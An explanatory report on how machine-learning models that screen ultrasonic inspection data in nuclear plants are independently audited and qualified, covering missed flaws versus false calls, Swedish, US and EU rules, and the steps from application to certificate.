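# Independent safety auditing of machine-learning models used in high-consequence inspection

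## What is being audited, and why by an outsider?

Non-destructive testing (NDT) means examining a part for flaws without damaging it. Engineers X-ray welds, pass electric currents through tube walls, and send ultrasound into steel and examine the echoes. They take most care where a crack could kill people, as in reactors, aircraft and railway axles. Trained people have traditionally read the results, but machine-learning models have begun to do some of this work. Somebody has to judge whether the models do it well enough.

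In an independent safety audit, a body that neither built the model nor stands to gain from its use decides whether to accept it for a stated job. The auditor examines the model and the evidence for it, and usually tries it on test pieces with known flaws. The clearest worked example comes from nuclear power, where the Swedish Qualification Centre has approved a model for ultrasonic inspection at the Ringhals plant, according to *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a news item from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing.

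### The reactor-head inspection

A pressurised water reactor has a thick steel lid, the vessel head. Between 60 and 80 openings, called penetrations, run through it, each holding a long metal tube that lets operators control the nuclear reaction from outside. The tubes are exposed to heat and pressure, and some contain a nickel alloy that tends to crack slowly in reactor water.

Inspectors examine the tubes while the reactor is shut down for maintenance. A machine moves an ultrasonic probe over the inner surface of each tube. The probe sends pulses into the metal, and the system records the echoes and the probe's position in a file. A crack disturbs the pattern of echoes, but so do welds, changes of shape and ordinary noise. An analyst then reviews the files.

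According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), inspecting one head yields the equivalent of four miles of data, of which perhaps a quarter inch, or about one part in a million, deserves a closer look. The magazine cites an estimate of 90 minutes to review a single penetration, or 90 to 120 hours for a whole head. Analysts work in shifts around the clock, under pressure to return the reactor to service.

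A model can help a plant by greatly reducing the amount of data its analysts have to examine. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US power industry, helped develop the model that Ringhals uses, which screens the recordings and marks the places an analyst should examine. In field trials it marked around 3 percent of the data. For four miles of metal, that would be more than 600 feet, nearly all of it sound. Because EPRI helped develop the model and published the trial figures in its own magazine, it is reasonable to want someone else's figures as well.

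### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Conventional software can do the screening if programmers can write down what a crack looks like, as they have for years for simple inspections with clear signals. Harder inspections depend on a human inspector noticing how a signal changes as the probe moves and telling a flaw from a stray echo. Iikka Virkkunen, who heads the Finnish developer Trueflaw, explains in ASNT's *Machine Learning Is Here Now to Make the Inspector's Life Easier* that nobody has managed to turn that skill into a workable set of rules.

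Supervised learning avoids the problem by using examples. Developers gather recordings of flawed and sound metal and label each one with the correct answer, either the location, type and orientation of a crack or "no crack". The training program feeds a recording through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error slightly. After many repetitions, the outputs mostly match the labels. But a model can fit its training examples closely and still fail on new ones (overfitting), so developers hold back some recordings for testing. Once satisfied, they stop the training. The model is then frozen, meaning it always gives the same output for the same data.

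A typical detection model gives each place in the recording a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for patterns that resemble the labelled flaws. The software reports every place whose score reaches a threshold. Two errors are possible. A missed flaw is a real flaw that scores below the threshold, and a false call is sound metal that scores at or above it.

Suppose the software scores a deep crack 0.9, a faint crack 0.4 and a harmless echo from a weld 0.5. With the threshold at 0.6, it reports the deep crack and misses the faint one. To catch the faint crack, the developer has to lower the threshold to 0.4, which also produces a false call on the weld echo. Lowering the threshold keeps every earlier report and can add new ones, so it never increases missed flaws or reduces false calls. To reduce both, the developer needs a better model that scores cracks and echoes further apart.

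Real models show the same trade-off between missed flaws and false calls. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial model on mock-ups of pipe welds, which are test pieces that imitate the real component and contain known flaws. The model found 92.5 percent of the flaws, missing three, but fewer than half of its reports pointed to a real flaw. A newer version found every flaw but made more false calls. The team also compared two experimental networks on a section of steel pipe. One missed 8 of 270 flawed samples and made no false calls. The other missed only one flawed sample but made 183 false calls on 327 sound samples. These were different models, so the figures do not show the effect of changing one model's threshold, but a buyer choosing between them would face much the same trade-off.

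A single accuracy figure hides all this. In another of the team's trials a network reported nothing whatever. It missed all 128 flawed samples and still scored 73 percent for accuracy, because the other 352 samples were sound. On a real reactor head, where sound metal outweighs the interesting part by a million to one, a model that never reported anything would look almost perfect. An auditor therefore counts the two errors separately, and counts misses by flaw size too, since a deep crack matters more than a scratch. (The chance that an inspection reports a flaw of a given size is its probability of detection.)

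The errors also have different consequences. A false call takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time and perhaps requires a further scan. Thousands of false calls eliminate the promised time saving, and analysts may start to dismiss the marks without much thought. A missed flaw can be far more serious. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, cooling water leaked through a cracked tube in the reactor vessel head, and boric acid in the water corroded a cavity into the head's steel. Workers found the cavity by chance in 2002 while repairing cracks. If they hadn't, continued operation might have ended in a loss-of-coolant accident, according to the lessons-learned summary *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

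So it makes sense to accept many false calls to avoid one miss, and EPRI's developers set their model to favour detection. How many to accept is a matter of judgement, which training can't determine. False calls prolong the plant's outages. Misses also put the plant's neighbours at risk, and they take no part in choosing the threshold.

### Test, audit, certificate, decision

People use "approved" and "validated" loosely, and it helps to separate four things that the words may refer to.

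Developers test their own models first. EPRI, for example, led the development and validation of its head-inspection model, with field trials at member plants in 2022 and 2023. Such trials can be thorough and honest, but the people who built the model also chose the test data, set the pass mark and decided when to stop testing.

In an independent audit, someone else makes those choices. European nuclear inspection has an established form of independent audit called qualification, carried out by a qualification body. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Inspection Qualification* (2010), an overview from the network of European nuclear operators that developed the method, describes two sources of evidence. One is the technical justification, a document that gathers the reasoning, modelling and experiments supporting the system. The other is practical trials on mock-ups. In a blind trial, neither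 the model's developers nor the inspectors know where the flaws are.

An auditor in this sense must be an outsider, but must also have been asked to pass or fail the product. Elen and colleagues, who work at two US national laboratories, did not build the commercial model, and they graded it against flaws they knew. Their study was a useful independent test, but nobody had asked them for a pass-or-fail decision.

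A certificate follows a successful audit and covers only what it names. Certificates for people and for inspection systems are easy to confuse. The usual personnel certificate shows that an inspector has broad knowledge of a method such as ultrasonics. Qualification of an inspection system is stricter, because it shows that a given combination of equipment, procedure and people can find particular flaws in a particular component.

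The last decision is the regulator's, which concerns the plant and its licence. A regulator sets or reviews the requirements for qualification and may check whether the plant, as licensee, has met them. A case from the United States shows that a certificate may not settle this decision. In the US, an inspection procedure receives a qualification statement after a successful demonstration, and a change to any essential setting requires a new one. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Framatome Inc., No. 99901300/2019-201* (2019) records that revision 13 of one company's head-inspection procedure had no such statement. By the end of their visit, the commission's staff could not tell whether the revision had changed anything essential, and so whether some examinations had met the legal requirement. The same question will arise for models, whose developers can issue a new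 version in an afternoon.

### The case for an outsider

The most obvious reason for using an outsider is that the developer and the plant both gain financially if the model passes. The developer can sell the model, and the plant can shorten its outage. EPRI Journal reports that Vattenfall, which operates Ringhals, wanted to shorten the outage. Buyers usually check sellers because they suffer if the goods are bad, but here the buyer is less of a check than usual because it also benefits from a pass.

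Operators have an incentive to pass a doubtful model, but they also have reasons to catch its mistakes. A plant operator answers to the regulator for safety, and a leak means repairs, lost output and unwelcome attention. Operators sometimes check past inspections for missed defects. In 2013 the owner of the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina paid EPRI to review the previous year's recordings of its reactor head. EPRI's reviewers found a crack about a quarter of an inch long that two fully qualified analysts had missed, and the operator shut the reactor down for repairs, according to the NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Plant* (2013).

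That case also shows that an organisation's independence depends on its relationship to what is being audited. EPRI was an outsider to the 2012 inspection, but it is not an outsider to a model it developed itself.

A stronger reason is probably that missed flaws stay hidden. When a model flags a flaw that isn't there, an analyst checks the spot and finds nothing, and the developer can hear about it the same day. But if the model misses a crack, the plant restarts and runs normally, and everyone involved counts the inspection as a success.

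The Palisades plant in Michigan provides an example involving human analysts rather than a model. In November 2018, workers noticed dried boric acid around one of the head tubes, a sign of a leak. The inspection contractor had just examined that tube by ultrasound. When NRC inspectors asked whether the recordings contained anything suspicious, the contractor's staff looked again and found a crack all the way through the tube wall. A wider review found cracks in two more tubes. According to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant, Unit 1* (2019), analysts had misapplied the steps for classifying such signals at all seven examinations between 2007 and 2018, although the cracks were already detectable in the 2007 recordings. The analysts had not seen a crack starting on the inside of a tube since about 2002 and were concentrating on the outside.

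All of those analysts had records showing that they could find inside cracks in mock-ups, and the industry had demonstrated that the procedure worked. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) adds that nobody carried out an independent review. The NRC rated the safety significance of the event as very low, but the error lasted eleven years and was discovered because of a stain and an outsider's question.

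Developers hear about false calls quickly and often, but they hear about misses late or never. A developer who responds to customer complaints could therefore gradually raise the model's threshold for reporting a flaw, without any bad intent. A blind trial corrects for this because the auditor knows where the flaws are and can count the misses during the trial.

The remaining reason is that an auditor can't read a trained network's weights the way they can read a written inspection procedure. With a written procedure, the auditor can ask why each criterion should work, and the physics of sound in steel often explains it. In *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), ENIQ acknowledges that criteria learned in training may be more obscure than the experience of human inspectors, and expects the case for a model to rest more on experiment than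 on physical reasoning. It matters a good deal who chose the tests if the evidence consists mainly of their results.

Human inspectors cannot put everything they know into a procedure either, so the contrast with models is easy to overstate. In one respect a model is easier to examine than an inspector, because fatigue and exam-day effort do not affect a frozen model. Its performance in a trial should therefore carry over to the plant, provided the plant's data resemble the trial's. Much of the trouble arises when the data differ. Virkkunen, who sells such models, calls machine learning "notorious in providing great demos but then failing in unexpected ways" in real applications.

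An auditor of such a model must therefore answer three questions. Is the model reliable enough for this job, on these components, at this threshold? Have the developer and the plant honestly recorded the remaining risk, including the flaws the model may still miss? And could the auditor have withheld approval, given who pays for the audit and who is waiting for the result?

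## Where is an independent audit required by law?

An auditor can stop a plant from using a model only if the plant needs the auditor's approval. The law requires that approval for some inspections. For others, the developer either hires an auditor because customers expect it or doesn't hire one.

Statutes and regulations bind the people they address. Technical standards are private texts that bind only when a law or contract adopts them. Guidance is advice, although a company that ignores its regulator's guidance will probably face more questions.

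As of late 2026, the clearest legal duty to use an outside party comes from a Swedish nuclear regulation first issued in 2008, though the relevant section does not mention machine learning. The EU's AI Act, although written specifically for such technology, would probably let the maker of a crack-detection model do its own assessment.

### Sweden

The Swedish duty is in chapter 3, section 11 of SSMFS 2008:13, a regulation on mechanical equipment in nuclear plants from the country's radiation safety authority, Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten (2008). Section 11 covers non-destructive testing of reactor pressure vessels and of other equipment in inspection groups A and B. The licensee assigns equipment to group A (highest risk), B (lower risk) or C (slight risk) according to the relative risk that damage would harm the fuel, release radioactive material or start an unintended chain reaction. A pipe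 in group C therefore needs no qualified inspection under this section, whether or not the inspection uses a model.

For everything section 11 covers, the licensee may use only an inspection system that has passed qualification for the kinds of damage likely in that type of equipment. The system must detect the damage, characterise it and measure its size. The licensee can skip measuring the size if it repairs or replaces the part at any sign of damage, instead of calculating whether the part is strong enough to stay in service.

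The licensee must also ensure that an outside body supervises and assesses the qualification. That body must have a suitable organisation, technical competence, a quality system and "an independent and impartial position", according to the English translation in the Swedish nuclear power companies' *Qualification Scheme for Qualification of NDE Systems in Sweden* (2021). The regulator must approve the body.

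The duty falls on the licensee, not the model's developer. A foreign developer breaks no Swedish rule by selling an unqualified model, but a Swedish plant can't use it for these inspections. Under the scheme, an inspection company can also seek qualification before any plant has commissioned it, and it then takes on the relevant parts of the licensee's work.

Section 11 applies to "inspection systems" in general. A model that screens recordings is part of such a system, so it must be qualified along with the probe, the procedure and the analysts. Sweden could therefore deal with the Ringhals model under an existing rule. But because the rule is so general, it gives the qualification body no instructions about models. It doesn't require anyone to examine the training data, ask how the developer chose the threshold or confirm that the model is frozen.

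The regulation also does not set a figure for how many flaws an inspection may miss. The companies' English translation refers to systems that "reliably detect" defects, but the Swedish sentence has no word for "reliably". The licensee specifies the detection target, which is the smallest flaw that the inspection must find with certainty, and the qualification body draws up the procedure for testing it. The strictness of the audit therefore depends largely on decisions made outside the regulation.

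Chapter 4 sets a looser rule for repairs, manufacturing and installation. The licensee may use either a qualified system or a "well-proven" one, which experience has shown to detect and characterise the relevant faults reliably. A vendor would struggle to call a new model well proven because there is little experience of using it. An established inspection to which the vendor adds a model is harder to classify. Under the companies' scheme, the licensee investigates whether a system counts as well proven and how much qualification it needs, so the licensee is the first to judge whether to involve an outsider.

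SSMFS 2008:13 still appears to be in force. Its consolidated text includes amendments up to 2022, and *Nuclear Facilities*, an undated page from Swedac, the national accreditation authority, lists it among the requirements for accrediting nuclear inspection bodies and testing laboratories.

Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet* (2026) amended the nuclear activities act, the statute above the regulation, from 1 August 2026. The act's new section 10 d requires licence holders to ensure that someone assesses whether their plants and equipment meet the safety requirements. The government explained in its bill, Regeringen's *Kärnämneskontroll och bedömningar av överensstämmelse med säkerhets- och strålskyddskrav* (2026), that the duty already existed in lower-level rules, but that the act did not state who was responsible for making sure that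 testing and inspection took place.

Ringhals and Forsmark, two of the operators, supported clearer rules but asked whether the government intended to clarify the existing rules or expand them. Uniper, an energy company with nuclear subsidiaries, saw a risk of more checks and reporting. The government replied that the new power to issue regulations is meant to correspond more clearly to the existing regulations, and that it would consider changes to those regulations when someone proposed them.

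Section 10 d does not itself require an independent assessor. According to the bill, manufacturers, suppliers, contractors, licensees and accredited bodies can all carry out the assessments. Section 10 e lets the government, or the authority it designates, decide by regulation when an assessment needs a special body and what standards that body must meet. For inspection models, the independence requirement therefore still comes from SSMFS 2008:13. The act contains a general duty to assess, but a change to the regulation could alter who does the assessing.

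The state can revoke a plant's licence if the licensee neglects its assessment duty and the lapse matters substantially for safety. The radiation safety authority questioned whether a missed assessment could ever be that serious. The government agreed that a missed assessment alone should not normally lead to revocation, but said the breach might be serious enough if a proper assessment would have caught faults. The authority can also take milder measures, such as ordering a licensee to comply.

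The companies' qualification scheme is not law, although people in the trade may treat it much as if it were. The three nuclear operators wrote it as their common interpretation of the regulation and also based it on ENIQ's European methodology. That methodology is advisory too, and Swedish plants follow it because the operators chose to adopt it. Section 11 would allow a qualification body to accept another method, provided the body remained independent and kept the regulator's approval.

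### United States

American nuclear plants must by law meet a standard written by a private engineering society, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Section XI of ASME's boiler and pressure vessel code covers the inspection of nuclear plants in service, and its Appendix VIII covers the qualification of ultrasonic inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes Section XI legally binding by incorporating it into its regulations, with conditions.

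Appendix VIII was a response to failures of human inspection. In the 1980s inspectors were missing cracks in the piping of boiling water reactors, and the NRC came close to forcing plants to shut down until they had repaired or replaced the pipes, according to EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026). EPRI, the NRC and the owners of those reactors first agreed on a programme of testing and training. The NRC then proposed formal rules for every plant, and an industry committee developed the requirements that ASME published as Appendix VIII in 1989.

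The appendix requires blind trials of inspectors, procedures and equipment. Candidates must find and measure flaws in samples that reproduce those in real components, and a training certificate or well-written procedure is not enough. In principle, this suits machine-learning models well, because the trial tests results and nobody has to explain how the model reached its answer.

The power companies wanted one programme for the whole industry and picked EPRI to run it. They began funding it in 1991, and the first qualifications, for piping, followed in 1994. After inspections in the early 2000s found cracking in nickel alloys, including in a reactor-head penetration, EPRI added mock-ups of the affected parts. According to EPRI Journal, the programme has more than 700 mock-ups and has completed over 20,000 qualifications, covering more than 1,000 people and 100 procedures.

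The Swedish regulator must approve the qualification body, and the regulation explicitly requires that body to be independent. In the United States, the power companies selected and funded EPRI, the organisation that runs the demonstrations, and the main safeguards are the secrecy of the test flaws and the NRC's oversight. These safeguards have worked tolerably well while the candidates were other companies' inspectors and procedures, but if EPRI's own inspection model entered the programme, EPRI would be testing its own product.

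EPRI has not yet settled how a model should qualify. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists an industry presentation called "AI Qualification Protocol Development" for the January 2026 session of the annual NRC and industry meeting on non-destructive testing. In August, EPRI Journal still described the work as a priority. The work includes building a process for requalifying a model whenever its algorithm changes, and it requires close coordination with regulators and the organisations that write the codes.

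The existing requalification rule, which was at issue in the Framatome case, depends on changes to a procedure's essential settings. This makes it hard to apply to retraining, which can change every weight in a model without changing the written procedure. A protocol will have to define which of these changes count as essential, or each plant and vendor will guess for itself.

The technology may be ready before the protocol is. In conference slides on NRC-sponsored work, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) judged that machine-learning systems were nearly able to pass performance demonstration tests for ultrasonic inspection. They also noted a possible shortage of certified analysts, which gives the industry a reason to adopt these systems quickly.

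For now, American plants use EPRI's model mostly alongside the formal inspection. The earlier field trials ran separately from it, and in 2026 EPRI Journal described the model as supporting "inspection oversight" at three plants, with NRC staff observing some of the work. Using a model as a second look after qualified analysts have done the required examination is legally different from letting it decide what the analysts see. Ringhals chose the second arrangement, so its model had to go through qualification. EPRI Journal reported in 2025 that Ringhals had no suitable mock-ups, so EPRI shipped American ones, which the Swedish qualification body examined and approved. The Swedish certificate has no automatic standing in the United States.

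#### The NRC's position

The NRC has no separate rule for inspection models. In June 2023 it began reviewing whether its regulations could accommodate AI. It reported in October 2024 that staff had gone through the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found the framework generally sufficient, though clarification or further guidance might help in some areas.

Approval can be hard to get even when a framework permits something. In slides from September 2025, NRC staff acknowledged that where there is no guidance, both applicants and evaluators have difficulty judging whether an application is complete. The staff recommended talking early, through pre-application meetings and shared drafts. This is sensible advice, but it favours large vendors that already know the staff, and it leaves the standard of evidence to be worked out case by case.

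At the January 2026 meeting, NRC staff also gave their perspective on using AI and machine learning in non-destructive examination. The NRC (2026) agenda schedules their talk for twenty minutes, after two national laboratories' talks on their evaluations of such models. A staff talk may indicate what reviewers will look for, but it doesn't bind the commission or change what a licensee must do.

EPRI Journal reported in December 2025 that the regulators were signalling support for uses that keep analysts involved, while fully automated analysis would need much more evidence and changes to the rules. An encouraging reading is to be expected from EPRI, but the distinction it draws seems plausible.

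An executive order of 29 September 2026 introduced the term "super intelligence", and NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence (AI)" with "super intelligence (SI)" in its communications. Unless a page indicates otherwise, the two terms refer to the same technologies. A thorough search of NRC documents therefore needs both terms, since recent pages may use only "SI" and most older ones use only "AI". An NRC page about super intelligence may simply describe software for sorting event reports.

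### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling one, its maker must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. This is called conformity assessment, and who carries it out depends on why the system counts as high-risk.

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws already require an outside body to assess. For example, EU medical device law generally requires a company that sells software for diagnosing disease to get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Under the Act, the notified body is to check the AI requirements in the same assessment.

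Other systems count as high-risk because they are used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. For nearly all of these uses, the maker carries out the assessment itself. But makers of biometric systems need a notified body unless they have fully applied recognised standards or specifications that cover the Act's requirements.

A model that reads ultrasonic recordings of a reactor head does not clearly belong to either category. EU law on pressure equipment, which seems the most relevant product law for a reactor vessel, excludes equipment designed for nuclear use whose failure could release radioactivity. The list of sensitive uses includes safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. A lawyer could argue that the model is such a component because a missed crack endangers people, but another could answer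 that it processes recordings during an outage and takes no part in operating anything.

The Act does not require an outside assessment of the model under either lawyer's reading. If the model is on the list, its maker must produce a good deal of documentation but carries out the assessment itself, and if it is not, the Act requires no conformity assessment.

The AI Act's high-risk duties are not yet in effect. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products. The Act doesn't replace the nuclear rules, so from the end of 2027 a Swedish plant might use a model that has been assessed twice, by its maker under the AI Act and by an independent body under SSMFS 2008:13. Accepting the maker's declaration in place of the independent certificate would be a mistake.

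### Aviation and shipping

Aircraft and marine equipment are regulated largely under their own EU product laws rather than the AI Act. The EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws, but the Act does not impose its own conformity assessment on aircraft parts.

The binding rule on inspection in European aviation requires an approved maintenance organisation to ensure that staff who carry out non-destructive tests on aircraft structures and components are qualified under a recognised standard. Like the personnel certificates in nuclear work, this qualification covers the inspector's knowledge, not the performance of any model.

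The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has mostly published advice on machine learning. In March 2024 it issued the second version of a concept paper on systems that assist people or work with them, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on more formal provisions for trustworthy AI. Neither requires anyone to hire an auditor. Two standards organisations, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have worked jointly on ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain machine learning. Such a standard gains legal weight when an aviation authority recognises it as a way of complying with its rules. ARP6983/ED-324 is aimed at products such as aircraft systems, so a workshop that uses a model to read scans of a turbine blade would have to work out how much of it applies.

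Classification societies are private bodies that set technical rules for ships' hulls and machinery and check that ships comply. International law requires ships to meet the structural rules of a recognised society, so those rules are binding in practice. The societies also publish guidance, which is not binding. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* covers the development, validation, deployment and governance of the kind of model that nuclear plants are adopting. Lloyd's Register describes the note as advisory and as no replacement for mandatory requirements. Qualified personnel and their organisations remain responsible for the result. DNV, another large society, has a recommended practice on assuring AI-enabled systems in general, which is also voluntary unless a contract requires it.

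A shipowner or an insurer can write such guidance into a contract and require an outside assessment. The developer then owes the audit to its customer, who can waive it, whereas section 11 does not let a Swedish licensee waive the audit.

The position in late 2026 is as follows.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Who must check | What they check | Does it name machine learning or AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
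| Sweden: SSMFS 2008:13, chapter 3, section 11 | Yes | An independent body with the regulator's approval; the licensee must arrange this | The whole inspection system, for reactor vessels and equipment in groups A and B | No |
| Sweden: nuclear activities act, section 10 d | Yes, since 1 August 2026 | The licensee must ensure that someone does; regulations decide when it takes a special body | Whether plant and equipment meet safety requirements | No |
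| United States: ASME Section XI, Appendix VIII | Yes, through NRC regulations | EPRI runs the industry's demonstration programme; the NRC oversees plants | Procedures, equipment and people, on flawed samples | EPRI is still developing an AI protocol |
| EU AI Act: products | Yes, from 2 August 2028 | Generally a notified body, under the product law | The product, including the Act's AI requirements | Yes |
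| EU AI Act: listed uses | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | The maker itself, except for some biometric systems | The Act's AI requirements | Yes |
| Aviation: EASA concept paper | No | Nobody, on the strength of the paper alone | Suggested objectives for machine-learning systems | Yes |
| Shipping: Lloyd's Register guidance note | No, unless a contract adopts it | Nobody, on the strength of the note alone | Recommended practice for inspection models | Yes |

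## Who does what, from application to certificate?

The Swedish regulation requires an independently assessed qualification but doesn't specify the steps. The plant operators' scheme divides the work among the parties, and *Qualification Process* (Hjern, 2022) describes how the Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC) does its share as the qualification body. Neither text mentions machine learning, so a model takes much the same route as a new probe or scanning method, with some changes that ENIQ, the European operators' network, recommends.

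### The five parties

The licensee starts the process by gathering the component's drawings, material certificates and repair history. It works out which flaws could develop in the component, sets the detection target, and then hires the inspection vendor and the qualification body. The Swedish nuclear power companies require the licensee to take an active part in all contact between those two, which makes it harder for the vendor to settle a problem privately with the qualification body.

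The inspection vendor supplies the equipment, the written inspection procedure and the analysts, and normally writes the technical justification. The vendor must be an accredited laboratory, which means an accreditation body (Swedac, for a Swedish company) has checked its competence and confirmed that it is a third party. SQC can't issue a certificate for the procedure until the vendor is accredited.

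The scheme has no separate role for a company that develops a model. Trueflaw and EPRI developed the model for Ringhals, but the inspection vendor was Wesdyne, according to ASNT. Such a vendor is responsible for a model that others trained. If the qualification body asks where the training data came from, the vendor must get the answer from the developer, who may regard it as a trade secret.

The qualification body writes the rules for each qualification, reviews the vendor's documents, prepares the blind mock-ups, supervises the trials, and issues the certificates, which it can also withdraw.

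An accredited inspection body is separate from the qualification body and takes no active part in the qualification. Before the qualification, it reviews the licensee's calculation of how large a flaw the component can tolerate. The accredited inspection body, rather than the qualification body, is supposed to notice if the licensee's engineers have underestimated how fast cracks grow, because a model can then pass an honest trial that tested it on cracks of the wrong size. After the inspection at the plant, it certifies that an accredited laboratory used a qualified system and covered everything in the inspection programme.

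The regulator approves the qualification body and its technical instructions, and hears appeals against that body's decisions. Under the scheme, the regulator has no other regular task in an individual qualification.

| Party | Supplies | Decides | Signs or issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee | Component data and a description of the possible flaws | The detection target, and whether the procedure is ready to submit | The order for the qualification; its approval of the procedure |
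| Inspection vendor | Equipment, analysts and any model | How to carry out the inspection | The inspection procedure and, normally, the technical justification |
| Qualification body | Blind mock-ups and supervision of the trials | Whether the evidence and the trial results are good enough | The plan for the qualification, the report and the certificates |
| Accredited inspection body | A review of the flaw calculations | Whether the inspection at the plant met the regulations | A certificate of conformity for that inspection |
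| Regulator | Oversight of the qualification body | Who may act as qualification body; appeals | Approval of the body and its technical instructions |

### What the licensee must settle first

A large project needs at least two years between its start and the inspection, according to *PBM2 Appendix 1 Process Description*, the planning part of the operators' scheme. Much of the early work goes into the detection target.

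The licensee sets the detection target by working backwards from the largest flaw the component can safely tolerate. Suppose a pipe can tolerate a crack 8 mm deep, and cracks of the expected kind grow by up to 3 mm between inspections. A crack 5 mm deep today could reach the limit by the next inspection, so the inspectors have to find it now. The licensee often also subtracts the possible error in measuring depth, so an error of 1 mm would lower the target to 4 mm.

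The target therefore depends on how often the plant inspects. If cracks in this example grow at a steady rate, doubling the interval doubles the growth to 6 mm and cuts the target to 1 mm. A model that qualified at 4 mm might be no use for the new schedule.

The scheme also lets the licensee base the target on what it expects the inspection system to achieve, rather than on the safety calculation, and complete that calculation later, before the inspection at the plant. This could suit a vendor with a new model, who can propose a flaw size that the model finds easily. But the calculation may then show that the component can't tolerate flaws of that size, which would make the certificate useless for that component.

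The licensee writes a document setting out its requirements. The vendor usually writes a separate qualification strategy, which explains how it intends to meet them. If a vendor applies without a commission from a plant, there is generally only the strategy, which must then also include the requirements.

### From initial review to certificate

SQC first reviews these documents. The licensee, the vendor and SQC also hold a start-up meeting to discuss the mock-ups, the schedule, the risks and the handling of confidential material such as hard drives.

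An application can fail at this point if nobody can specify the types and positions of the flaws to be found. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) allows an inspection to target flaws that engineers have already found in the same kind of component or have reason to expect. A purely precautionary inspection, which has no such specification, can't be qualified. A developer therefore couldn't obtain a certificate for a model that finds "anything unusual", although the same model might qualify for finding particular kinds of crack.

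SQC then writes a plan for the individual case, which it calls the qualification procedure. The plan states what each part of the inspection system must achieve and how SQC will judge the results. SQC must produce it by the time the document review begins, so the parties know the criteria before they see any trial results. SQC normally keeps to the edition of its technical instructions that applied when the licensee placed the order. The licensee and the vendor may comment on the plan. Under ENIQ's general list of steps, the plant operator may also refuse it, which could be a problem if the operator objects because the trial is too hard.

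SQC next reviews the technical justification, checking whether the vendor has identified everything that could significantly affect the result and whether the mock-ups fairly imitate the real component and its flaws. SQC makes its final decision on the mock-ups only after this review, so a weak justification can delay the trials. Because mock-ups take a long time to make, ENIQ allows manufacture to begin once the relevant part of the justification is ready.

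SQC also reviews the inspection procedure, which the vendor and the licensee must already have approved. The instructions must be clear enough that anyone who follows them reaches the same conclusion. ENIQ considers a procedure unsuitable for qualification if it doesn't describe the decision steps in full, because the results could depend too much on the experience of whoever applies it.

A neural network fits this requirement awkwardly because nobody can write down its decision steps in a form an analyst could follow. ENIQ's guidance on machine learning acknowledges this and allows the parties to treat a frozen model like any other software package, with a version number and a record of revisions. The written procedure should then specify the version, the threshold and the recording quality the model needs, since a change in any of these could alter the result.

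Trials follow the document reviews. SQC can qualify the equipment, the procedure and the people separately. For the procedure, the vendor normally works on open mock-ups, whose flaws it may know, while SQC's staff supervise each step from calibration to reporting. This tests whether the written instructions produce signals that reveal the flaws. ENIQ expects the vendor to explain and justify the results in full detail, and notes that it can help to ask for the explanation before revealing where the flaws are. Individual analysts then take a blind trial. SQC requires a procedure to detect every flaw at or above the detection target, but allows analysts a few misses.

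The alternative is a system qualification, in which one team uses the complete system on blind mock-ups. It applies only to that team and system, and replacing any part, including a person, requires a new assessment. This would be a cumbersome way to approve a model that many analysts will use.

After a failed trial, the vendor must show that it has dealt with the cause. If an analyst failed, this requires at least documented training. If a procedure failed, it requires an additional or improved technique, supported by a technical justification and practical tests. SQC's report of a failure may not suggest remedies, because SQC would then be judging its own advice at the next attempt.

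Hjern limits a failed analyst or system to one further attempt within a year, but sets no such limit for a failed procedure. This difference could become important for models, because a developer can retrain one in days, and each attempt reveals a little about the blind flaws, even if SQC announces only a pass or a fail. After enough attempts, a model might pass because of a lucky change rather than a real improvement. Using fresh flaws for each attempt would be prudent.

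SQC writes a report after the qualification and, if the result is a pass, issues certificates for the parts that passed. If the system can't meet a requirement, ENIQ allows all the parties to agree on a weaker one, or the qualification body can state the limitation on the certificate. For example, a certificate might cover finding cracks but not measuring them. An analyst's certificate lasts five years. Certificates for procedures and equipment stay valid indefinitely unless something significant changes.

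### How to keep a blind trial blind

A blind mock-up should be as difficult as an open one without revealing its flaws. Manufacturers use the same technique to create the flaws in both, so a vendor can practise on realistic pieces. The licensee normally specifies the flaws for the open mock-ups, while SQC specifies those for the blind ones and keeps the specification secret.

A manufacturer's artificial flaws must produce realistic signals in the inspection equipment, so SQC normally compares their signals with those from real flaws, separately for each inspection method. A manufacturer with a new technique must first make a sample, which examiners scan and then test destructively. Each finished mock-up generally also undergoes a "fingerprint", a check that its flaws match the specification. A 2016 edition of *PBM2 Appendix 1 Process Description* requires SQC to carry out or monitor this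 check on blind mock-ups, since anyone who does it could learn the answers.

For blind trials, SQC normally asks for twice as much unflawed metal as flawed metal, by length, to test whether candidates can tell a flaw from a harmless echo. ENIQ recommends enough flawed and unflawed zones to reduce the influence of luck.

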